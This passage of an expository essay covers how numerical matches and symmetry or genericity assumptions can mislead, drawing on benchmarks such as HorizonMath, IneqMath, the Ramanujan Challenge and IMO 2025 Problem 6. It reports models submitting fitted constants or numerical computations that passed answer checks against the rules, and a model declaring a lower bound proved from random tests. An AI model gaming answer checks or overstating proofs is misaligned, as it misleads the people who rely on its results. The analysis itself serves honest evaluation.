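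For I₀, n is 3 and d is 1, so the threshold is three digits. If no coefficient exceeds 4, the nearest competitor to the true relation is 4E/3 ≈ 1.801, and the value 1.77 is already enough to rule it out. If the coefficients can go up to 9, then 1.77 also fits (E + 5K)/6 ≈ 1.7702 and (5E + 4K)/8 ≈ 1.7712. More decimals rule these out, but how many a solver needs depends on whether E and K were guessed in advance. A solver who picks two constants from a list of 100 has 4,950 pairs to try. Assuming the other constants are similar in size to E and K, the expected number of false matches with one-digit coefficients is roughly:

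| Decimals of I₀ known | E and K guessed in advance | Any two constants from a list of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 15 |
| 9 | 0.0000003 | 0.0015 |

A solver who doesn't know the constants needs about four extra matching digits here. Someone who sees only the final formula can't tell how many pairs the solver tried, so a five-decimal match could be strong evidence or almost none.

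A false formula for ζ(3) shows the rule at work with larger numbers. Lima (2009), in *Approximate expressions for mathematical constants from PSLQ algorithm*, ran PSLQ with 24-digit arithmetic on ζ(3) and six other quantities: 1, π² ln 2, π ln² 2, ln³ 2, ln³(1 + √2) and πG, where G is Catalan's constant, about 0.916. It returned the coefficients 10, 394, −11, 283, −472, −209 and −186. The resulting formula gives ζ(3) correctly to 21 decimals, then fails:

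- Formula: 1.202056903159594285399**58993**...
- ζ(3): 1.202056903159594285399**73816**...

Lima presented the formula as an approximation and checked it to 30 digits. Seven constants with three-digit coefficients allow about 10^21 combinations, so agreement to 21 decimals is about what we should expect by chance.

### Searching without a list of constants

Solvers often have no idea which constants to try. Stoutemyer (2021), in *How to hunt wild constants*, tested several programs built for this situation, including the Inverse Symbolic Calculator, which looks a number up in a table of about 30 million precomputed values. Stoutemyer entered the first digits of an expression whose absolute value is 5.123557917.... Five digits, 5.1235, gave 38 matches, and the rounded version, 5.1236, gave 360 matches that did not include the correct expression. With seven digits, 5.123557, only the correct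 expression remained. Many matches are to be expected with five digits, because 30 million entries share 90,000 possible five-digit beginnings, or roughly 330 entries for each.

The calculator can also apply about a hundred transformations to a number, such as adding 3/7 or taking a logarithm, and look up each result. This mode produces about a hundred times as many matches and requires at least ten digits. Other programs build formulas in order of complexity. Given a sum equal to 7.0895773641..., one such program, RIES, found 4√π (about 7.0898) before finding a formula that matched to the limit of the machine's precision. Its search covered up to 7 × 10¹³ possible matches in under four minutes.

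Stoutemyer recommends computing more digits and checking which candidate formulas still match. WolframAlpha, a website that can suggest formulas for a decimal, needed 11 digits to identify (1 − 2√3 + π)/(1 + √3 + π), and it also listed two wrong formulas. Given 18 digits, it listed the right formula again, with two new wrong ones in place of the old. One of these was 26534199π/722703038, which uses 17 digits in its coefficients to match an 18-digit number. As a rule of thumb, Stoutemyer distrusts a formula unless it matches at least about six more digits than the total number of digits, operators and functions it contains.

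### HorizonMath

HorizonMath has 113 problems, 10 of which are already solved and are used for calibration. Some problems ask for an object, such as a set of Latin squares, that a program can check completely. Most ask for a closed form, and for these the program can check only the numerical value. It accepts an expression whose value matches a reference value to 20 decimal digits, or to all of the reference's digits if it has fewer than 20.

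As the ζ(3) formula shows, an incorrect expression with large coefficients can match 20 digits, so the benchmark also restricts the form of an answer. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, checks each submission and rejects any that computes the value numerically, encodes the decimals in a large fraction, or contains constants that look fitted. It must not reject an expression just because it is unproven, and the rules explicitly allow conjectures with small integers and simple structure.

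The ban on fitted constants makes the 20-digit check much stronger. In a relation between three constants with one-digit coefficients, the choice of coefficients can account for about 3 of the 20 matching digits, so the other 17 test the relation. The coefficients in Lima's formula can account for all 20. That formula would pass the numerical check, but coefficients such as 283/394 would violate the ban. The formula I₀ = 2E − K/2 would satisfy both requirements, whether a model had derived it or found it with PSLQ.

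The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved 13 of the 113 problems. For six of those, either no solution had been published or the model's answer improved on the best published result. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved three of the six. Experts verified all six solutions. Four are closed forms, including I₀, for which the models' answer matches the integral to 140 digits. Wang and colleagues still call a numerical match a strong conjecture until someone proves it.

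For I₀ they also print a derivation:

1. A classical identity, Landen's transformation, combines E and K in the integrand into a single E. A change of variables then gives I₀ = (8√2/π) ∫₀¹ (1 − x²)/(1 + x²)³ · E(1 − x²) dx.
2. Integration by parts replaces E with K. The result is (2√2/π)F″(1), where F(k) is the integral of k·K(1 − x²)/(k² + x²) for x from 0 to 1.
3. Known transformations give F(k) = π/(2√(1 + k²)) · K(1/(1 + k²)).
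4. Differentiating twice and setting k = 1 gives I₀ = 2E − K/2. The parameter 1/2 appears here because 1/(1 + k²) is 1/2 when k = 1.

This settles the formula but doesn't show how GPT-5.4 Pro found it. OpenAI keeps the model's reasoning private, and the submitted code contains only the final expression, Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function.

#### Answers that matched but broke the rules

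Wang and colleagues counted the submissions that passed a numerical check and then failed the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex had 50, GPT-5.4 Pro had 43, and GPT-5.6 Sol Max had 16. The other models they list had between 4 and 13 each. They argue that judging by numerical agreement alone would have greatly overstated what the models can do.

However, these counts include answers that are not fitted closed forms. Of the seven rejected answers that Wang and colleagues print, five sum a series, approximate an integral or solve an equation numerically, so they calculate the requested number without identifying a closed form for it. The other two contain fitted constants. One, for an integral from the theory of random walks on a four-dimensional grid, adds π/104 to a plausible special-function value. The other has the coefficients 11/146 and 1/1813961.

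The π/104 answer evaluates to 0.30986672, while the integral is 0.30986678. They agree to only seven decimals, not 20, so this answer must have passed a looser check than the benchmark's stated one. Some of the 50 and 43 may therefore be rough fits that a strict 20-digit comparison would have rejected.

#### Five digits in the prompt

To discourage fitting, HorizonMath shows models at most about five digits of each target. According to the table above, five decimals leave around 15 false matches for a solver choosing from 100 constants, so the restriction hinders a model that has no other information about the answer. In one of the printed reasoning traces, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to identify the volume of a space associated with a knot by adding up multiples of special-function values, worked out by hand to two decimals. It wrote that it was going to fail and submitted an incorrect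 guess.

But a model that can run code doesn't need the prompt to supply the digits. The problem states the integral, and a few lines of Python can evaluate I₀ to 50 digits. The rules forbid numerical integration only in the submitted answer, so a model can still use it beforehand. The full prompt for I₀ gives no decimals, so any model that matched digits would have had to compute them. HorizonMath also excludes kinds of problem that PSLQ can solve directly. I₀ isn't obviously one of these, but it becomes one once a solver considers E and K at 1/2.

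Showing few digits is most effective when the target is hard to compute, for example because its defining series converges very slowly. Otherwise the digits are more useful as a check. On a calibration problem, DeepSeek V4 Pro worked through an integral to get ln 3/(24π²), then compared it with the given value, 0.0046380. Five digits were plenty to confirm a simple formula the model already had.

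### Agreement to hundreds of digits

Checking more digits rules out accidental matches at a predictable rate, but it is less reliable when two different quantities are close for a mathematical reason. For example, the sum of ⌊n·tanh π⌋/10ⁿ over n = 1, 2, 3, ..., where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, agrees with 1/81 to 268 decimals, but the two are not equal.

The sum of ⌊n tanh π⌋/10ⁿ over n ≥ 1 is very close to 1/81 but not equal to it. Since tanh π is about 1 − 0.0037279, n tanh π is about n − 0.0037279n. As long as 0.0037279n is below 1, rounding down gives n − 1, and if that held for every n, the sum would be exactly 1/81. But 0.0037279n first exceeds 1 at n = 269, where rounding down gives n − 2. The terms from there on are too small, which makes the total error about 10⁻²⁶⁹. PSLQ would therefore return 1/81 as a very strong match at any precision up to about 260 digits.

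Other examples also depend on a hidden small quantity:

- The integral of cos(2x)·cos(x)·cos(x/2)·cos(x/3)··· from 0 to infinity is less than π/8 by about 7.4 × 10⁻⁴³. Like the Borwein integrals, it describes a random walk, here with steps of exactly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in either direction.
- Add up e^(−n²/10¹⁰) over all integers n, divide by 100,000 and square the result. This agrees with π for more than 42 billion digits. The sum approximates the area under a bell curve, and its relative error is about 2e^(−π²·10¹⁰).

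Mathematicians understand all three, and a solver is unlikely to meet one by accident. But these examples show that matching a certain number of digits is not, in general, a proof.

Relations that PSLQ finds with many digits to spare have a much better record. Its most famous discovery, from 1995, is

π = Σ 16⁻ᵏ · [4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, ...

With this formula, a computer can find the millionth digit of π in base 16 without calculating the earlier ones. Bailey and Broadhurst think it is probably the first important new formula for π that a computer discovered. Nobody had suspected it, but the proof is short. Since 1/(8k + j) is the integral of y⁸ᵏ⁺ʲ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, the whole series equals

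∫₀¹ 16(4 − 2y³ − y⁴ − y⁵)/(16 − y⁸) dy.

The integrand simplifies to 4y/(y² − 2) − (4y − 8)/(y² − 2y + 2). Its first part integrates to −2 ln 2 and the rest to 2 ln 2 + π, so the integral equals π.

Bailey and Broadhurst describe many more formulas that began as PSLQ output, including some for sums such as Σ (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k)²/(k + 1)⁴ = 37π⁶/22680 − ζ(3)². Mathematicians later proved many of them. A model that submits a PSLQ relation with small coefficients and dozens of spare digits is therefore very likely to be right, so this method works well on problems where only the final answer is checked.

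### From a match to a proof

For some numbers, enough digits amount to a proof. Suppose a solver wants to know whether a + b√2 is zero, where a and b are integers of at most 1,000 in absolute value. The product (a + b√2)(a − b√2) equals a² − 2b², which is an integer, so it is either zero or at least 1 in absolute value. The factor a − b√2 is at most about 2,415 in absolute value, so a + b√2 is either exactly zero or at least 1/2,415 away from it, and four decimal places are enough to tell which. Similar bounds exist for all algebraic numbers, the roots of polynomials with integer coefficients. They serve the same purpose here as the bound on a polynomial's degree does in extrapolation.

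No comparable bound is known for most combinations of constants such as π, ζ(3) and Catalan's constant. Proving a formula for these requires finding an argument, and the decimals are little help with that.

The Ramanujan Challenge measured how hard this step is. The Ramanujan Machine Group, based at the Technion in Haifa, published ten problems about mathematical constants in *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI* (2026) and invited people to prove them with AI. The group had unpublished proofs for eight of them, and the other two were open. One of the eight concerns the continued fraction

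a₀ + b₁/(a₁ + b₂/(a₂ + b₃/(a₃ + ...))) = 6/(3 − π),

with aₙ = −220n³ − 484n² − 301n − 42 and bₙ = 4n²(2n + 1)²(5n − 4)(5n + 6). Anyone can check it numerically. Cutting the fraction off after zero, one, two and three steps gives −42, −42.378, −42.37505 and −42.3750800, while 6/(3 − π) is −42.3750798. A computer can continue to thousands of digits, but an answer-checked test that asked for the value of this fraction would need far fewer.

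*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome of the challenge, which ran in July and August 2026. When the problems came out, the leading models could not prove any of the formulas from a single prompt. Participants, who could guide the models and try repeatedly, sent in 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of written proofs. The organizers set aside superseded versions and graded 137 written proofs of the eight formulas. They judged 54 correct and 30 partial, and found major issues in the other 53. The success rate ranged from 10 of 19 for a formula for π + e to 2 of 11 for one about Catalan's constant.

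Each of the 137 submissions was an argument for a true formula, but only 39% were proofs. This doesn't measure how often models reach correct answers without proofs, because the organizers supplied the formulas and the participants chose which problems to enter. It does show that much of the work of proving a formula remains even when the correct formula is known and can be confirmed to any number of digits.

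The same gap appears when submissions are grouped by the kind of code participants attached. Only 6% of the written proofs were correct when the code relied on numerical checks, compared with 52% when it verified steps symbolically in a computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas exactly. The tools may not explain the whole difference, since stronger participants may also have preferred symbolic methods, and a single reviewer graded each part of a submission. Still, a symbolic calculation can be a step in a proof, while agreement to a thousand digits is only more evidence for a formula everyone already believed. The organizers accepted a derivation in an established computer algebra system for the challenge, but noted that a published proof must meet a stricter standard.

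One of the open problems was to prove that a certain integral along a curve associated with a knot equals 4π²/85, a formula that someone had found by numerical matching. The coefficients 4 and 85 have only a few digits between them, so a high-precision match was already strong evidence. Sorani and colleagues report that one participant submitted a complete proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Of the other three Lean submissions they evaluated, one proved only partial results and two stated the theorem incorrectly.

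## Assuming symmetry or typical behaviour in optimization problems

Fitting a formula to small cases and matching a decimal both start from values that the solver has computed correctly. In an optimization problem, which asks for the largest or smallest value something can take, even computing a correct value is hard, because the solver would have to compare every allowed configuration. A common shortcut is to compute the value for the configuration that looks best, usually the most symmetrical one or the first that comes to mind. The calculation may be correct, but the answer depends on the unjustified claim that no other configuration does better.

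### When averaging justifies the guess

Suppose a problem asks for the largest area of a triangle with perimeter 12. A solver who assumes that the best triangle is equilateral gets sides of 4 and an area of 4√3, about 6.93, which is correct. The proof uses Heron's formula, which gives the square of the area as 6(6 − a)(6 − b)(6 − c), where a, b and c are the sides. The three brackets are positive and add up to 6, and three positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Their product is therefore at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the area is at most √48 = 4√3.

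The same assumption fails for the smallest value of

f(x, y) = (x² + (1 − y)²)(y² + (1 − x)²).

Swapping x and y leaves f unchanged, so a solver might look only at points where x = y. At those points, f equals (x² + (1 − x)²)², which has a minimum of 1/4 at x = 1/2. But f(0, 1) = 0, and f is never negative, so the minimum of f is 0.

Convexity separates the two problems. A function is *convex* if its value at the average of several points is never more than the average of its values at those points. A set is convex if it contains the average of any of its points. Suppose that a convex function on a convex set has some symmetries, such as reorderings of the variables, that change neither the function nor the set. Apply every symmetry to any point and average the results. The average is a symmetrical point of the set. Since the function has the same value at all the points being averaged, its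 value at the average is no larger than at the original point. So for every point there is a symmetrical point at least as good, and a solver looking for the minimum needs to consider only symmetrical points. For a maximum, the function has to be concave, which means that its negative is convex.

The triangle problem meets this condition because the logarithm of the area is a concave function of the sides. Averaging the six orderings of (a, b, c) gives an equilateral triangle whose area is at least as large as the original's. In the other problem, f is 0 at (0, 1) and (1, 0) but 1/4 at their midpoint, so averaging two optimal solutions produces a worse one.

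### What symmetry guarantees without convexity

Without convexity, symmetry still gives a weaker guarantee, a principle due to Palais that Dennis The discusses in *The Principle of Symmetric Criticality in Gauge Theory*. Roughly, a configuration that is critical among the symmetrical ones is critical among all of them. This holds for every finite group of symmetries and for many infinite ones. "Critical" means that the slope is zero in every direction, which is true at a smooth minimum but also at a maximum or a saddle point.

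The point (1/2, 1/2) is a saddle point of f. Substituting x = 1/2 + u and y = 1/2 + v gives f = 1/4 + 2uv + (u² + v²)². A solver who looks only at points with x = y, where u = v, sees f rise from 1/4 as u moves away from zero. But when v = −u, f falls from 1/4 and reaches 0 at u = ±1/2.

William Waterhouse's 1983 article in the *American Mathematical Monthly* on whether symmetric problems have symmetric solutions gives conditions that rule out most saddle points. If every reordering of the variables leaves both a smooth function and a smooth constraint unchanged, then a point where all the variables are equal is a local maximum or minimum on the constraint, except in degenerate cases. This is because the reorderings mix all the directions that the constraint allows, so the function has to curve the same way in each of them. The result doesn't apply to the example f because f has no constraint,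 and swapping x and y doesn't mix the direction along the line x = y with the direction across it.

Even where the result applies, it doesn't establish whether the point is a maximum or a minimum, or whether a distant point gives a better value. For non-negative numbers a, b and c that add up to 3, a² + b² + c² has its minimum, 3, when all three are 1, and its maximum, 9, at (3, 0, 0).

The result also needs the full set of reorderings, and many problems have fewer. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, print a solution by OpenAI's model o4-mini to a problem of this kind. The task is to find the smallest C for which

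abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab ≤ C

holds for all positive numbers a, b, c, d and e that add up to 5. The model noted that moving every letter one place along leaves the expression unchanged. It claimed that any maximum inside the allowed region must therefore have all five numbers equal, and answered 5. That is the correct answer.

The same argument fails if the expression has products of two letters instead of three. The sum ab + bc + cd + de + ea is also unchanged when every letter moves one place, and it equals 5 when all five numbers are 1. But with a = b = 2.5 and the other numbers close to zero, it comes close to 6.25. This is the correct constant. We can call the largest number a, so de ≤ da, and the sum is at most (a + c)(b + d + e). The two factors add up to 5, so their product is at most 6.25. o4-mini's argument gives the false answer 5 here, so it isn't a valid proof of the correct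 answer to the original problem.

### Marking the steps as well as the answer

The o4-mini solution comes from IneqMath, a benchmark that Sheng and colleagues built to measure how often this happens with inequalities. Former olympiad medallists wrote its 200 test problems. Of these, 96 ask for the best constant in an inequality, and 104 ask which relation holds between two expressions, with six options. A program could mark these answers alone, and always giving the most common answer would score 18%. IneqMath instead uses five judges, each a language model with one task. One compares the final answer with the correct one, and the other four each look for one kind of flaw:

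- **Toy cases.** The solution draws a general conclusion from special values, such as all variables being equal.
- **Logical gaps.** It skips a step that needs an argument.
- **Approximations.** It calculates with rounded decimals where the reasoning has to be exact.
- **Computation.** It makes an arithmetic error.

A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five judges. Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models, and IneqMath's public leaderboard has since added others. The last column below gives the share of correct answers whose solutions the judges accepted.

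| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and steps | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| Grok 4 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.0% | 15.5% | 21% |
| o3-pro | 68.5% | 46.0% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 71% |

Grok 4 has the highest answer score on the leaderboard, and GPT-5 has the highest overall score. Checking only answers would rank Grok 4 well above GPT-5, although GPT-5 produced about six times as many solutions that passed every check. The newest models on the leaderboard in February 2026 were from August 2025, so these figures don't describe today's best models.

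Across the models in the original evaluation, 85% of solutions failed the check for logical gaps and 60% failed the check for toy cases, while only 7% contained an arithmetic error. So the models usually calculated correctly but left out the argument for why the calculation settled the question.

A solution that fails a check can sometimes be repaired. One problem asks for the smallest value of (a + 1/a)² + (b + 1/b)² for positive a and b with a + b = 1. The model o4-mini assumed that symmetry puts the minimum at a = b = 1/2 and gave the correct value, 25/2. When asked to criticize its solution, it noted that symmetry makes the slope zero at 1/2 but doesn't rule out a zero slope elsewhere. It then showed that (x + 1/x)² is convex, since its second derivative, 2 + 6/x⁴, is positive. Convexity ensures that replacing both a and b with their average, 1/2, can't increase the sum.

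The judges also make mistakes. In all four errors that Sheng and colleagues print, a judge accepted a flawed solution. In one, the model set a = b = c and correctly used calculus to find the minimum under that restriction. The toy-case judge approved the solution because the calculus was sound.

Another problem asks for the smallest C such that x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C whenever x, y and z lie between 0 and 1. The solution assumes "without loss of generality" that y = z = 1, which turns the expression into −x(x − 1)², with values from −4/27 to 0. This would give C = 0, but the solution drops the minus sign from the minimum and answers 4/27. That answer happens to be correct, because with y = 0 and z = 1 the expression is x²(1 − x), which reaches 4/27 at x = 2/3, and no other choice of y and z gives a larger value for any x. The logical-gap judge accepted this solution as well.

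### The tiling problem from the 2025 olympiad

In the inequality problems above, the symmetric guess usually gives the right value, but in the sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the natural guess is almost twice the correct answer. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles must follow the grid lines and may not overlap.

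The correct answer is 2112 tiles. As with Turbo the snail, the obvious plan isn't the best one. It leaves the squares on a diagonal uncovered, so in an n × n grid the first and last rows need one strip each and every other row needs two. That makes 2n − 2 tiles, or 4048 for n = 2025, and no tiling around the diagonal uses fewer.

The diagonal first stops being optimal at n = 4, where it needs six tiles. Five are enough if the uncovered squares in rows 1 to 4 are in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3. One 2 × 2 tile then fits in the middle, with four 1 × 2 tiles around it like the sails of a windmill. This arrangement looks the same after a quarter turn, and the diagonal is its own mirror image, so a solver who assumes symmetry still doesn't know which to try.

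*IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) gives the general answer as n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. The table compares it with the diagonal and with a formula GPT-5 guessed from small cases.

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal: 2n − 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 4048 |
| GPT-5's guess: (3n − 1)/2, rounded down | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 3037 |
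| Correct | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 2112 |

#### Why 2112 is correct

The windmill extends to every grid whose side is a perfect square. Since 2025 = 45², the uncovered square is in column 1981 of row 1 and moves 45 columns to the left with each row, reaching column 1 in row 45. Each later block of 45 rows repeats the pattern one column further right than the block before. The rest of the grid is covered by 44² = 1936 tiles of size 45 × 45 and 4 × 44 = 176 smaller tiles around the edge, for a total of 2112.

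This shows that 2112 tiles are enough. To show that fewer are never enough, take any arrangement of uncovered squares. Choose a longest chain of these squares that rises from left to right and a longest chain that falls, and let a and b be the number of squares in each, respectively. Extend both chains to the corners of the grid. They cross once and divide the grid into top, bottom, left and right regions.

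For each uncovered square, the proof marks the neighbour above it if the square is in the top region, below it if in the bottom region, and to its left or right if in the left or right region. An uncovered square on one chain borders two regions and gets two marks, and one on both chains gets four. Checking each pair of regions shows that the smallest rectangle containing any two marked squares also contains an uncovered square, so no tile can cover two marked squares. Matilda therefore needs at least one tile for each mark inside the grid. At most one mark falls outside each edge, so she needs at least n + a + b − 4 tiles, or n + a + b − 3 if the chains share a square.

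A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres states that ab is at least n, so for n = 2025 the sum a + b is at least 90. If it is 91 or more, there are at least 2025 + 91 − 4 = 2112 marks. If it is exactly 90, then a = b = 45, and we can choose chains that share a square:

1. Group the uncovered squares by the length of the longest falling chain that ends at each. There are 45 groups.
2. The squares in a group form a rising chain, so a group has at most 45 squares. Since there are 2025 squares in total, each group has exactly 45.
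3. A falling chain of 45 squares takes one square from every group, so it shares a square with a rising chain of length 45.

This again gives 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2112 marks.

#### What models answered

At the olympiad in July 2025, only six of about 600 contestants solved the problem. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experimental models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 of 42 points, with full marks on the other five problems and none on this one. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) infers from the absence of partial credit that no language model found the right number. It also reports an OpenAI researcher's claim that the company's model knew it didn't have the answer.

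Models have reported 4048 both as an upper bound and as the minimum. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had models write a solution and then repeatedly check and correct it. They told the model not to guess, and to report a proved bound if it had nothing better. According to Neurohive's summary of this work, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Achieved Gold Medal Performance at IMO 2025*, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 4048 as an upper bound, which is correct because 4048 tiles are enough. In *Vibe Reasoning*, however, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 the problem without guidance, and it stated that 4048 was the minimum.

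Wu and colleagues then told GPT-5 to compute small cases with code. The exact values for n = 2 to 8 showed that 2n − 2 was wrong, and the model replaced it with the formula in the middle row of the table. That formula fits all seven values but fails at n = 9. It also fails at n = 1, which GPT-5 had not computed. The answer there is 0 because the only square stays uncovered.

The researchers then suggested that perfect squares might be special. GPT-5 looked at n = 4, 9, 16 and 25, found the windmill pattern, and derived the formula n + 2√n − 3 and the answer 2112. This answer would have received full marks on a test that checks only the final answer, although the model had again assumed that a natural construction was optimal. Exhaustive search is already infeasible at n = 16, so the model's counts for 16 and 25 showed only what the windmill achieves, not whether another construction does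 better.

For the lower bound, Wu and colleagues switched to Gemini 3 Pro, which proposed marking squares along the two chains. In the condensed exchange they print, the model tested its rule for choosing the marks on 100 random arrangements with n = 10, found that it worked in 98% of them, and declared the bound established. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a rigorous proof, but a lower bound has to hold for every arrangement, so a rule that fails on some of them doesn't yet prove the bound.

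Complete solutions followed in 2026. In February, lean-tom (2026), in *Formalization of IMO 2025 P6 (the Matilda problem)*, announced a Lean proof of about 4,700 lines, written with help from Gemini 3 Pro. In May, *STAR-PólyaMath* (2026) described a system of cooperating AI agents that reached 2112 with both a construction and a lower bound. An agent that checks the others' work rejected an unsupported claim that a 2112-tile tiling exists and required an explicit rule. A script then listed the 2112 rectangles and confirmed that they cover 4,098,600 squares, which is 2025² − 2025. The construction also ended a plan to prove that at least 2700 tiles are necessary.

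The answer has been public since July 2025, so a newer model that submits only "2112" may have memorized it. *ComBench* (2026), an olympiad combinatorics benchmark published in June, requires a proof and a construction that a program can check. None of the models it evaluated solved the tiling problem to that standard, including GPT-5.5, the strongest, which averaged 65.4% across the benchmark. The evaluation predates GPT-6 Astra.

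### Assuming that no coincidence occurs

Waterhouse's result holds "except in degenerate cases", and a solver who applies it without checking for such a case is making a *genericity assumption*. This is the assumption that the object in question behaves like a typical one, with no special coincidences. It is common in problems that ask for the number of solutions of a system of equations. Two equations in x and y, of degrees m and n, typically have mn solutions if we allow complex numbers. Two equations of degree 2 should therefore have four, but these two systems have fewer:

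- x² + y² = 1 and y = x² − 1. Replacing x² with y + 1 in the first equation gives y(y + 1) = 0. The solutions are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so there are three. The curves touch at (0, −1), where two solutions coincide.
- x² + y² = 1 and (x − 1)² + y² = 1. Subtracting one from the other gives x = 1/2, and then y = ±√3/2, so there are two. The other two solutions lie at infinity, as they do for any two circles with different centres.

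The assumption can fail even when the question is about typical objects. In 1848 Jakob Steiner counted the conics (curves of degree 2, such as ellipses and hyperbolas) that touch five given conics. Each condition is an equation of degree 6 in the coefficients of the unknown conic, so he multiplied the five degrees and got 6⁵ = 7776. For five typical conics the correct number is 3264. The product is wrong because the five equations also have infinitely many false solutions, since the square of any line's equation has degree 2 and satisfies all five.

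A valid derivation can still start from the product of the degrees, as long as it then accounts for solutions that coincide, lie at infinity or don't represent an actual object of the kind in question. For two equations this is often a short calculation, and testing random coefficients can't replace it. A program that solves a thousand random pairs of degree-2 equations will find four solutions practically every time, but the question's author may have chosen a particular pair because it is an exception.

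## Using unproved conjectures and probabilistic estimates as premises

A solver who assumes that two curves meet in the typical number of points can usually test the assumption with a short calculation, but no such test can settle a conjecture that specialists have failed to prove. A result proved only by assuming an unproved conjecture is called a *conditional result*. The theorem is "if the conjecture holds, the answer is N", so a solver who submits only N has left out the condition.

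### Stated premises, silent premises and unfinished searches

The most careful practice is to state the assumption, so that readers know exactly what still needs a proof. *A non-abelian large sieve and Artin's primitive root conjecture* (2026) proves a well-known conjecture about primes "assuming the non-abelian large sieve inequality", and gives this condition in its abstract.

Unstated assumptions often enter through code. Epoch AI lets models use SymPy, a Python library for algebra, on FrontierMath. SymPy's primality test is exact below 2⁶⁴, but above that it uses the Baillie–PSW test. No composite number is known to pass Baillie–PSW, but this hasn't been proved impossible, and Carl Pomerance has argued heuristically that infinitely many do. A count of 25-digit primes that relies on SymPy's test looks like an exhaustive computation, but it assumes without proof that every number that passed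 is prime.

The third practice is to search up to some bound and then assume that no further solutions exist. For example, how many positive integers can't be written as ab + bc + ca, where a, b and c are different positive integers? A search up to a million finds 65, the largest of which is 1848, and 65 is the correct answer. The search makes this very plausible, because a number near a million has about 500 such representations on average. But that average doesn't rule out a rare exception above a million. In 1973 Peter Weinberger proved the list complete assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Without that assumption, one or two more exceptions remained possible.

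For decades, computer searches found only two sets of three integers whose cubes add up to 3: {1, 1, 1} and {4, 4, −5}. A solver asked how many such sets exist could have used a rough estimate to see that 2 was probably wrong. There are about N³ triples of integers of size around N, and the sums of their cubes are spread over a range about N³ wide. The expected number of triples whose cubes add up to 3 therefore stays about the same each time N doubles, which suggests that there are infinitely many solutions but that they become very rare as the integers grow. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a third solution, whose two largest numbers have 21 digits each.

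### Estimating the number of twin primes

The estimate for the cubes is a *probabilistic heuristic*, meaning it treats a fixed mathematical object as if it were random. Mathematicians use such heuristics most often for primes. Near a large number n, about one number in log n is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. The heuristic therefore treats each n as prime with probability 1/log n, independently of the others.

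Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. In this model, n and n + 2 are both prime with probability about 1/(log n)². Integrating this probability from 2 to 10⁸ gives a prediction of 333,530 twin prime pairs below 10⁸.

This estimate can't be right as it stands, because the same calculation predicts about as many prime pairs n, n + 1, and the only such pair is 2 and 3. The model ignores divisibility by small primes. For each prime q, the correction is the ratio of the true chance that q divides neither n nor n + 2 to the chance under independence, (1 − 1/q)².

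| q | Chance under independence | True chance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | 15/16 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | 35/36 |

For q = 2, n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, so the true chance that neither is divisible by q is 1/2. For an odd q, two of the q possible remainders of n make n or n + 2 divisible by q, so the chance is 1 − 2/q. Multiplying the corrections for all primes gives about 1.32032, and the estimate becomes 440,368. The true number of twin prime pairs below 10⁸ is 440,312, so the estimate is too high by 56, or about 0.013%.

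Hardy and Littlewood published this estimate as a conjecture in 1923. The corrections for any fixed list of small primes are exact, but the derivation also assumes, without argument, that the primes have no other relevant dependence. An answer derived this way could still earn credit on a test. Suppose the problem is to find the limiting ratio of the number of prime pairs that differ by 6 to the number of twin prime pairs. Only the correction for q = 3 differs. The chance that 3 divides neither number is 2/3 for pairs that differ by 6 and 1/3 for pairs that differ by 2, so the heuristic gives the answer 2.

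### Maier's theorem

The random model is less reliable for short intervals. It predicts about (log x)² primes between x and x + (log x)³, and implies that the ratio of the actual number to this prediction tends to 1 as x grows. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that for some arbitrarily large x the interval contains at least about 0.5% more primes than predicted, and for others it falls short by a fixed percentage, so the ratio does not tend to 1.

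Small primes are again the reason. Let P be the product of all primes up to some bound y, and consider the stretch of h numbers after a multiple kP. The number kP + j is divisible by a prime up to y exactly when j is, so the same positions are ruled out for every k. In the model, the fraction of positions left is the product of (1 − 1/q) over the primes q up to y. But if h is y³, the true fraction is about 0.5% higher. Averaged over many values of k, each remaining position gets its full share of primes, so some stretches must contain more primes than the model predicts.

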